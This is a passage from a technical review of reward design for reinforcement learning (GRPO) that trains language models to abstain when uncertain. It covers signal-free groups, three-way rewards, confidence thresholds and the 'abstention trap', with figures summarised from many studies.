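If each reply has probability s of being correct, all G replies fail with probability (1 − s)^G. For a group of eight, this is about 17% at s = 0.2 and 66% at s = 0.05. When s is below about 0.08, more than half of such groups provide no signal. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore uses full-strength GRPO only for problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect replies. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups provided no signal at the worst point of one training run.

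A model's average pass rate can hide how many groups give no signal. Suppose a model always fails on half the problems and solves each of the others half the time, for an average pass rate of 25%. If every problem had that same pass rate, about 10% of groups of eight replies would be unanimous, meaning all wrong or all correct. The actual share is just over 50%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that such differences in difficulty can only increase the share of unanimous groups. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four and logged 800 groups from one run. Of these, 54.75% were all wrong and 14.5% all correct, for a total of 69.25%. The predicted total was 32% if every problem had the same pass rate.

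They report that at the start of another run, which used groups of two, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. These shares and the average pass rate of 32.5% are consistent with counting only two replies per problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails it twice in a row 49% of the time, so with more tries the model could probably have solved many of the problems counted as never solved.

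Many of the questions on which every attempt failed may not have been hard. The untrained model scored 25.5% on GSM8K in the main evaluation, but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 of the questions, with sampled replies of up to 512 tokens. The limit during training was 256 tokens. Truncated replies or badly formatted answers could account for many of the failures.

Hard problems are a more convincing source of groups in which every attempt fails in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026). The training set consisted mainly of problems rated at difficulty 8 in DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. On 1,000 held-out problems of the same difficulty, Qwen3-1.7B solved 32.8% at least once in 16 tries before training and 35.1% after ordinary GRPO, so a group of 16 would have contained no correct answer for about two-thirds of these problems.

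Other figures also include groups in which every attempt is correct. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded pass rates for 215,608 problems in Big-Math that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, trained a model on MATH with groups of eight and found that every attempt in the group received the same reward at 58.8% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, perhaps because the model solved more problems on all eight attempts. The groups with identical rewards used more than 46 million tokens.

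*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of questions had no correct reply during training of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At a share of 35%, replacing these all-wrong groups means sampling about 1.54 times as many problems. The paper also compares two versions of GRPO at many points in training and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct reply and the relative test score. A better model also fails fewer problems, so this correlation does not show that all-wrong groups hold a model back.

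Attempts in an all-wrong group can also fail in different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight attempts at a problem for which the model could run code. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a wrong program. All eight got zero advantage. If one had stopped early and admitted it had no solution, it would also have got zero.

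*What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step, since learning can stop while other measures still look healthy. For studying abstention, it helps to count all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, because "I don't know" is a sensible reply mainly to problems the model gets wrong on every attempt.

### Larger groups and extra attempts

The proposed fixes are meant to raise accuracy, and most work by making all-wrong groups rarer or by giving those groups a training signal. Their effect on abstention depends on the advantages they assign.

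The simplest way to get fewer all-wrong groups is to sample more replies. At a pass rate of 5%, the chance that every reply fails drops from 66% with eight replies to 3% with 69. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with this pass rate needs 69 replies to reach 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, while a problem with a 50% pass rate needs only 11. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K after GRPO training was 28.4% with four replies and 81.7% with eight, although the two settings also differed in reply length and batch size.

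A larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer, which gives every abstention in the group a negative advantage instead of zero. The factor G − 1 in the step formula reflects the same effect. If the model never solves the problem, no group size produces a signal.

Zhang and colleagues save computation by sampling extra replies only when the first eight all fail and stopping as soon as one succeeds. They then train on one correct and one incorrect reply. If the incorrect reply is an abstention, its advantage under GRPO is −1, compared with −0.38 in a group of eight with one correct reply.

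Discarding all-wrong groups, as *DAPO* does, also raises the average penalty on the incorrect replies that remain. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it multiplies the expected negative advantage of an incorrect reply by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)), where p is the chance that any one reply is correct. For G = 8 and p = 0.1, the factor is 1.92. It is this large because discarding removes the many cases in which an incorrect reply would have had zero advantage. Under a binary reward, the factor applies to abstentions as well as wrong answers.

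Their remedy doubles the advantage of correct answers on hard problems, which raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by about five points over the other methods they tried. Doubling also strengthens the push towards answering. If the model normally answers three-quarters of the time, the push rises from 0.76 to about 1.42 in the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions.

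### Advantages that do not depend on the group

Another approach replaces the group's average with a fixed standard. Nie and colleagues use what they call the Sign advantage,

A = 2r − 1

which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for every other reply. An all-wrong group then produces an update. They prove that, on average, this update increases the chance that at least one of G replies is correct, provided the model has some chance of success to begin with.

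In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, all eight replies now get −1, so the abstentions are penalised, whereas under GRPO they had no effect. Whether the model then answers more or less often depends on how the share of answers in the group compares with its usual rate. Suppose it usually answers 75% of the time. Pushing down one answer lowers the log-odds of answering by 0.25, and pushing down one abstention raises them by 0.75. With six answers and two abstentions, these effects cancel. Seven answers and one abstention lower the log-odds by 1 overall, while five answers and three abstentions raise them by 1.

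On a problem the model never solves, these effects average out over many groups because subtracting a fixed number from every reward does not change the expected gradient, a standard result that Bay and Yearick restate. On a problem the model sometimes solves, the average push is 2G·h(1 − h)p, or 16h(1 − h)p for a group of eight. Subtracting the group's mean from the same rewards of +1 and −1 gives 14h(1 − h)p. The Sign advantage therefore keeps the average push towards answering and adds noise on problems the model never solves.

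The gain in accuracy was large on GSM8K with groups of four, where seven runs averaged 73.8% with the Sign advantage and 28.4% with GRPO's group comparison. With groups of eight, the averages were 85.8% and 81.7%. But in the separate test with replies of up to 512 tokens, the model trained using the Sign advantage and groups of four scored 93.2%, compared with 85.3% for GRPO and 81.4% before training. Much of the 45-point gap may come from learning to finish within the token limit or to use the required format. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, the Sign advantage scored slightly lower than GRPO, 29.3% compared with 32.3%.

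For groups that still have no correct answer after the extra attempts, Zhang and colleagues compare each reply with an estimated pass rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of correct replies out of n. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0, so abstentions and wrong answers all fall below it by the same amount and get a negative advantage.

### Signals for individual tokens

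Yu and colleagues look for a signal inside each reply. Their method, EP-GRPO, gives more weight to tokens where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens, as measured by entropy. It also compares the probabilities that the current model and an earlier reference model assign to each token. Tokens with a higher probability under the current model are rewarded if the reply succeeded and penalized if it failed.

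When all rewards in a group are equal, EP-GRPO cannot use the advantage to tell success from failure, so it uses the reward. Every reply in an all-wrong group, including abstentions, then counts as a failure. The strongest penalty falls on tokens the current model has become more confident about. If earlier training had made "I don't know" more likely than it was in the reference model, EP-GRPO would tend to make it less likely again, even on a problem the model cannot solve.

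*Self-Retrospection Distillation* uses a teacher with information about what went wrong in the failed attempts to guide the model away from those mistakes. It does this for every reply with a reward of 0, so it would also treat an abstention on a solvable problem as a failure. Whether the model then abstains more or less would depend on the teacher's guidance.

### Starting from part of the solution

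A model can also learn from a problem it never solves on its own if training gives it the beginning of a correct solution. Beliaev adjusts the length of this prefix during training to keep the success rate near 50%, then shortens it to zero. The grade covers the whole solution, but the update leaves out the prefix tokens.

This changes an all-wrong group into a mixed one. Suppose a prefix turns six wrong answers and two abstentions into four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Beliaev, each abstention's advantage falls from 0 to −0.5, and the group's push towards answering is 1. That is reasonable when the model can often finish the solution from the prefix, but the push may carry over to the same problem without one.

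Unlike a change to the advantages alone, a prefix can make a previously hopeless problem solvable, so the model no longer needs to abstain on it. After training with prefixes, Qwen3-1.7B answered 48.2% of the held-out problems correctly, compared with 30.1% after ordinary GRPO with about the same amount of computation. The share it solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 35.1% to 56.3%. Of the problems it had failed in all 16 tries before training, it now solved about 17% in a single try and 22% within 16, without any prefix.

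For the other 78%, "I don't know" was probably still the model's best reply. If it abstained on one of these problems while working from a prefix, training made that abstention less likely whenever another reply in the group was correct. The method also needs a reference solution for each problem, so it can't be used on problems that have only a final answer unless a model first produces a correct solution.

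### The same group under different rules

The table uses the same group of six wrong answers and two abstentions. The last row changes the reward instead of the method of comparison.

| Rule | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO or Dr. GRPO, binary reward | 0 | 0 |
| Sign advantage | −1 | −1 |
| Estimated pass rate of 0.1, before any rescaling | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | −0.58 | +1.73 |

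The Sign advantage and the estimated pass rate give the group a signal, but they treat wrong answers and abstentions alike because the binary reward gives both the same score. With a three-way reward, ordinary GRPO favours the two abstentions whatever the size of the penalty, as it did in the earlier group of five wrong answers and three abstentions.

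## Choosing what a declined answer earns

A three-way reward needs a value for abstaining that lies between the values for a correct and a wrong answer. That value sets how sure a model has to be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. It also determines how many correct answers a developer gives up to avoid wrong ones, a tradeoff that several groups have measured.

### The same training with two rewards

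Wei and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, once with a binary reward of +1 or −1 and once with a three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1. They tested both versions on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Each cell of the table lists the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
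| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAG, no documents | 40.1% / 44.5% / 15.4% | 42.8% / 57.2% / 0% | 38.7% / 16.3% / 45.0% |
| All four sets, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% |
| CRAG, with documents | 48.8% / 43.5% / 7.7% | 60.3% / 39.5% / 0.2% | 56.6% / 19.4% / 24.0% |
| All four sets, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% / 8.2% | 52.2% / 47.7% / 0.1% | 44.4% / 18.8% / 36.8% |

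On CRAG without documents, the binary reward added 2.7 points of correct answers and 12.7 points of wrong ones, because the model stopped declining. The three-way reward produced 4.1 points fewer correct answers than the binary reward and 40.9 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models know about the same amount, the model trained with the three-way reward could have answered only about 9% of its declined questions correctly. The same calculation gives 21% on the four sets with documents. Both figures are well below 50%, the accuracy above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining under the three-way reward.

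The model still answered too often on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Without documents, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. This was true of every three-way run on MuSiQue, with either model.

The habit of declining did not carry over to the math problems in GSM8K, most of which the model could already solve. The Llama model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% of these problems and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training. A baseline trained by imitation to write "I don't know" on relabelled questions declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

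### When a group favours abstaining

Under the three-way reward, abstention rose in the pro-abstention groups, which contain no correct answer, and fell in what Wei and colleagues call anti-abstention groups, which contain at least one. The table shows the advantage GRPO assigns to each abstention in four groups of eight.

| Group | Binary reward | Three-way reward (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | +1.73 |
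| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.77 | 0 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | −1.29 | −0.71 |

The last three groups all count as anti-abstention, but the three-way reward penalizes abstaining only in the last. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. This is the same confidence threshold, applied to the answers in the group. Abstention may have fallen overall in the anti-abstention groups because most of them had more correct answers than wrong ones.

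They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention reward of r puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

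Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers (37.2 points, compared with 30.8 and 34.7). But that measure counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 beats the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. If it is worth minus half a point, the model trained with 0 beats the one trained with −0.5, by 25.2 to 23.1. The experiment supports 0 for users who value abstentions at about 0, but other users may want another value. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* accordingly treats the abstention reward as a setting to tune.

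### Raising the penalty for errors

A developer can instead keep abstentions at 0 and change the penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this method Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which inhabitants of an island always tell the truth and which always lie. About a third of the puzzles were hard. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident enough. They used the Dr. GRPO algorithm and set the penalty, λ, to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.

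With λ = 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. Mohamadi and colleagues report errors below 2% for λ of 1, 2 and 5, although their figures for λ = 1 (77.5% correct and 19.5% declined) imply that about 3% were wrong. With λ = 10, fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong and the model declined about 40% of the puzzles. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

The models abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. The model trained with λ = 1 declined about 60% of those and 10% of the easier ones. The model trained with λ = 10 at one point declined about 90% of all puzzles, then went back to answering most of the easier ones while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A model that had lost the ability to solve puzzles would not have recovered in this way.

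Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty to see which model suits which user. The model trained with λ = 0 averaged 0.837 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained with λ = 5 fell only from 0.659 to 0.547, which implies that about 0.6% of its replies were wrong. Based on these figures, the λ = 1 model scores higher than the λ = 0 model once the penalty for an error exceeds about half the reward for a correct answer. The λ = 5 model scores higher than both once the penalty is nearly five times the reward. A modest penalty is therefore enough to justify some abstention, at least on these puzzles.

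Further attempts can recover some of the correct answers lost to abstention. When the model trained with λ = 1 declined a puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times in all. The share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, compared with 85% for the model that always answers, while errors rose to about 7%. They also tried giving each puzzle to the most cautious model first and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. This produced 88.1% correct answers with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

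The penalty also shortened the replies. A reply that hit the limit of 4,096 tokens earned −1.5λ, so a model scored better by declining early than by reasoning until it reached the limit. With λ of 1 or 2, this cut the computation per reply by 25% to 30%. The reduction comes as much from the length rule as from the three-way reward.

### Announcing the penalty instead of training on it

It would take less work to leave training unchanged and state the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on 11 commercial and open models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The prompts allowed "I don't know" for 0 points and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On grade-school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10% wrong.

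Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) found much the same in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also asked each model for its confidence and calculated how it would have scored if a simple rule had used that number to decide when to decline. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, the rule would have raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model didn't use when deciding whether to answer. However, declining every question would have scored higher than the rule, at 0.

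In other tests, models did change how often they declined in response to the prompt. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit an abstention would earn on SimpleQA. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, all four declined more as the credit rose, but at credits of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a model that always declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also used SimpleQA questions and found that both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence helped predict whether it would decline. These results may differ from those of the earlier tests because these prompts gave the threshold, while a model told only the penalty has to work the threshold out.

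Small open models seem to respond more to an explicit option to abstain than to the stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a prompt line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking the stakes into account. The newest commercial models in all these tests date from late 2025.

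### Tying the reward to the group's success rate

The +1/0/−1 reward sets the same threshold of 0.5 for every question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that this treats all questions as equally difficult. They make the value of an abstention depend on p̂, the share of correct answers among the rollouts in the group that attempted one:

abstention reward = 1 − 2p̂

If every attempt fails, abstaining receives a reward of +1, the same as a correct answer. The reward is 0 if half the attempts succeed and −1 if all of them do.

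This rule keeps the threshold at p̂ = 0.5. An answer earns 2p̂ − 1 on average and an abstention earns 1 − 2p̂, which is larger only when p̂ is below 0.5. But the gap between the two rewards is twice as wide as before, so the model gets a stronger signal to decline questions it mostly fails and to answer those it mostly solves.

Under GRPO, using this value directly as a reward reduces the influence of rare correct answers to hard questions. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention reward of 0.67 raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and their measure of abstention rose by only 0.15. TIAR therefore computes ordinary GRPO advantages, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions. In the example, each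 abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37, while the correct answer's stays at 2.12.

The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for 20 steps and tested on *AbstentionBench*, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. On the six datasets reported in detail, TIAR's score differed from the plain reward's by −1.3 to +2.1 points for Llama and by −5.9 to +1.1 for Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could account for differences of this size. The benchmark's questions mostly have false premises, missing context or no known answer, whereas p̂ measures how hard an answerable question is for the model.

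### One model for many thresholds

Different users need different thresholds, and with a fixed penalty each threshold needs its own trained model. Training can instead include the threshold t in the prompt and set the penalty to match, at t/(1 − t). A user could then ask the finished model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model this way with GRPO, but the threshold had no effect on the model's behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a model of limited size has to specialize in one attitude to risk, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the training algorithm.

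Their argument starts from the observation that most GRPO groups contain only one or two distinct rewards. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 regardless of the penalty, and therefore of t. In a group of correct answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a negative advantage that doesn't depend on t either. The threshold should shift the balance between encouraging abstention in the first case and discouraging it in the second, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes its effect on both. The advantages still depend on t only in groups with all three outcomes, which are rare and become rarer during training.

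Without the division, each abstention in the group with six wrong answers gets an advantage of 0.08 for t = 0.1 and 6.75 for t = 0.9. This restores the signal, but high thresholds now dominate the updates and can make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change the threshold, because it scales every reward by the same positive number. At b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t, so the two advantages become 0.075 and 0.675.

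They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA problems, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with the fixed three-way reward of Wei and colleagues, or with the earlier method hardly changed as the threshold rose. Restoring the division by the standard deviation removed most of the threshold's effect, which supports the explanation. But holding b at 1 from the start also removed the effect, so the signal has to be strong early in training.

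The model only partly follows the request, reaching 81% accuracy instead of the requested 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, both model sizes gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question. The models were much better at recognizing mathematics problems they could not solve than facts they did not know.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a similar method. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with thresholds in the prompt and rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t, and found no consistent gain over three runs. The rewards may be the reason, since they match those of He and colleagues with b fixed at 1, a setting that failed in He and colleagues' own test, but the short training could also be the reason. Terven and colleagues did better by leaving the model unchanged and training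 a separate component to judge its answers. Compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, this selector accepted more answers to TriviaQA questions (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On another set of questions, NQ-Open, it scored lower than declining everything.

### The case for a binary reward

Many developers have good reasons to keep the binary reward. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, it produced the most correct answers on average for both models, with and without documents. With documents, Llama answered 52.2% of questions correctly under the binary reward and 44.4% under the three-way one. A company that competes on accuracy benchmarks would get a visibly lower score with the three-way reward.

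The extra errors may not matter where answers are very easy to check. If a program can test every piece of code or verify every proof, a model that attempts an answer instead of abstaining gains some chance of success and risks wasting some computation. Mohamadi and colleagues themselves recommend λ = 0 for such tasks.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a binary reward also encourages a model to explore the limits of its knowledge and raises accuracy even on tasks unlike those in training, whereas a fixed three-way reward can lead a model to decline everything before it has found the answers it is capable of finding. A binary reward has no penalty to tune, while a developer who wants a three-way reward has to estimate how much harm an error does in each use and build a grader that recognizes abstentions.

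Raw scores make the argument from accuracy look stronger than it is, because a model that always answers gets some questions right by luck. Comparing the models' ability is fairer when both answer every question. He and colleagues did this by setting the threshold to 0. Their smaller model got 57.4% of all the test questions right, compared with 58.2% for the same model trained with a binary reward. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Training a model to decline therefore need not reduce its ability much, as long as the user can switch off declining.

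A two-valued reward can also allow abstention, depending on which replies earn the 1. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives 1 to a reply that is entirely factually correct and 0 to any other. Qwen3 models trained this way learned to say "I don't know" and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with no loss in mathematics or programming. An abstention makes no false claim, which may be why training didn't discourage it. But if "I don't know" always earned 1, answering could never earn more, so something besides this reward must have kept the models answering.

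### What laboratories have disclosed

According to Kalai and colleagues, some of them OpenAI researchers, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A binary reward conflicts with that ranking, but any error penalty above zero is consistent with it, so the ranking does not determine the threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in evaluations but do not discuss the rewards used to train OpenAI's models. In its summary of the 2025 version of their paper, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain, but it also gives no reward values. GPT-5-mini leaves most SimpleQA questions unanswered, which suggests that some part of its training favours abstention. A three-way reward, imitation of written examples or a learned preference for honest replies could each produce this behaviour.

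Researchers at Meta and ByteDance have been more specific. Wei and colleagues and He and colleagues give complete reward formulas, but for experiments on openly available Llama and Qwen models. Neither paper connects its formula to the training of a commercial product.

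## Two ways a reward for declining fails: never tried, or always chosen

A developer can choose a sensible reward for abstaining and still end up with a model that never abstains or always abstains. The model never learns to abstain when abstentions are so rare in the rollouts that the reward is almost never given. It learns to always abstain when declining everything scores better than answering everything, and training pushes it to decline everything before it learns which problems to answer.

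### When no rollout abstains

If a model abstains on a problem with probability a, a group of G rollouts contains at least one abstention with probability 1 − (1 − a)^G.

| Abstention rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.48% |

A larger reward for abstaining doesn't change any of these numbers. When a group contains one abstention and seven wrong answers, a three-way reward gives the abstention a large advantage under GRPO, +2.65, so a few such groups can raise the abstention rate quickly. But a model that abstains at random also abstains on problems it can solve, and an abstention grouped with seven correct answers gets an advantage of −2.65.

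Before reinforcement learning, developers often warm the model up by training it to imitate written solutions. If every solution ends in a correct answer, this warm-up makes abstention even rarer. It raises the probability of the tokens in each solution, and because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, the tokens that would begin a refusal become less likely.

In *KARL*, a team at Tsinghua University trained two models this way on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had declined 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 32.5%. After supervised training on the reference answers, both declined 0.0%, there and on three other question sets. Most of Qwen's former abstentions became errors: its correct answers rose by 7.1 points and its wrong answers by 25.4. (The tests used the most likely token at each step, so sampled replies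 may still have included a few abstentions.)

A first phase of reinforcement learning with a binary reward can cause the same problem. When the team used only that reward for the first half of training, Llama stopped abstaining. In the second half, an abstention would have earned +1 whenever no rollout in the group was correct, but the model no longer abstained. It finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong.

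### Teaching the model to decline first

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, which used MATH, a set of competition problems. Their prompt told the model to answer only if it was certain, but IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct declined just 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, eight rollouts for each of 8,000 problems would include about 19 abstentions. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value in between for abstaining. After reinforcement learning alone, the model did not decline any problems.

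An added supervised stage trained the model on examples of declining, so that abstentions would appear in the rollouts. One version replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". Another followed a method called R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

| Training (reward for abstaining) | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
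| Reinforcement learning only (−0.25) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random examples first (−0.5) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning examples first (−0.5) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The examples did make the model abstain. Jha and colleagues point out that, compared with the untrained model, the random version roughly halved wrong answers and reduced correct ones by about 11 percentage points. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, it reduced correct answers by 31 points and wrong ones by only 8. It was right on 57% of the problems it answered, while the model that answered everything was right on 66%. Either it abstained on the wrong problems or the supervised stage had made it worse at mathematics.

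Random labels teach a model how often to decline but not when. R-Tuning labels do indicate when to decline, but a model trained on them still declined about 60% of questions after the supervised stage, and Jha and colleagues think it never recovered. They suggest using fewer examples of declining, perhaps 10% to 20% when the labels are random. Zhai and colleagues had more success with examples that declined only unanswerable problems and named what was missing.

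### When answering everything loses points

Suppose a model could only answer every problem or decline every problem. Chow's rule then applies to the whole training set instead of to each problem. With an average accuracy of p, declining everything is better when

λ > p / (1 − p)

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov tested how well this comparison predicts what a model learns. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, declined 2% of GSM8K problems before training and was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. That accuracy puts the critical penalty at 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties and tested the resulting models on 500 other problems.

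| Penalty (λ) | Relative to the critical penalty | Confidence threshold | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight tries. It probably solved some of those more than 90% of the time, so answering them would have earned points. Below the critical penalty, the models made the opposite mistake by answering most of the problems on which their accuracy was below the threshold. Average accuracy predicted the outcome far better than accuracy on each problem.

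The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty still answered 94% of the problems, although it should have moved towards declining everything. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the threshold of 0.75 within 40 steps, and after that answering earned more reward on average than declining. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, below the required 0.90, and answers disappeared from the rollouts between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before it stops attempting answers. The improvement did not come only from declining hard problems, since accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in a run that hardly abstained. The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty was also somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts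 and 1% of the others.

The race suggests starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model's accuracy has passed the higher threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on a logic task in which the model could bluff instead of proving its verdict. In three runs, it prevented the fall seen when the model trained on the harsher reward from the start. They did not try it on abstention, where the low-penalty phase has the opposite risk. That phase may remove every abstention, as the binary phase did in *KARL*, and the higher penalty would then come too late.

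Jha and colleagues' results on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, fit the same comparison. "I don't know" was one of the options, and both models chose it about 7% of the time before training, so the rollouts included plenty of abstentions. Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered, and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on 71%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
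| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention jumped when the threshold rose past its accuracy of 48%. Qwen, whose accuracy was above every threshold in the table, kept answering most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the difference between 7% and 78% is too large to be due to chance.

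### The abstention trap

A few kinds of reply group account for this early drift. The *KARL* team sampled eight replies per question and looked only at groups that mixed abstentions with other replies, since only those affect abstention. Most were pro-abstention groups, which contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer.

When Llama was trained on Natural Questions with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose early and accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most with a batch size of 64, where the model soon declined every question. From then on every reply scored 0, so learning stopped. The team calls this the abstention trap.

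Their remedy changes the reward and the order of training. If any rollout in a group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. This lowers the accuracy at which the updates start to favour answering on average. With one abstention and seven attempts in a group, that accuracy falls from half under the fixed reward to about a fifth.

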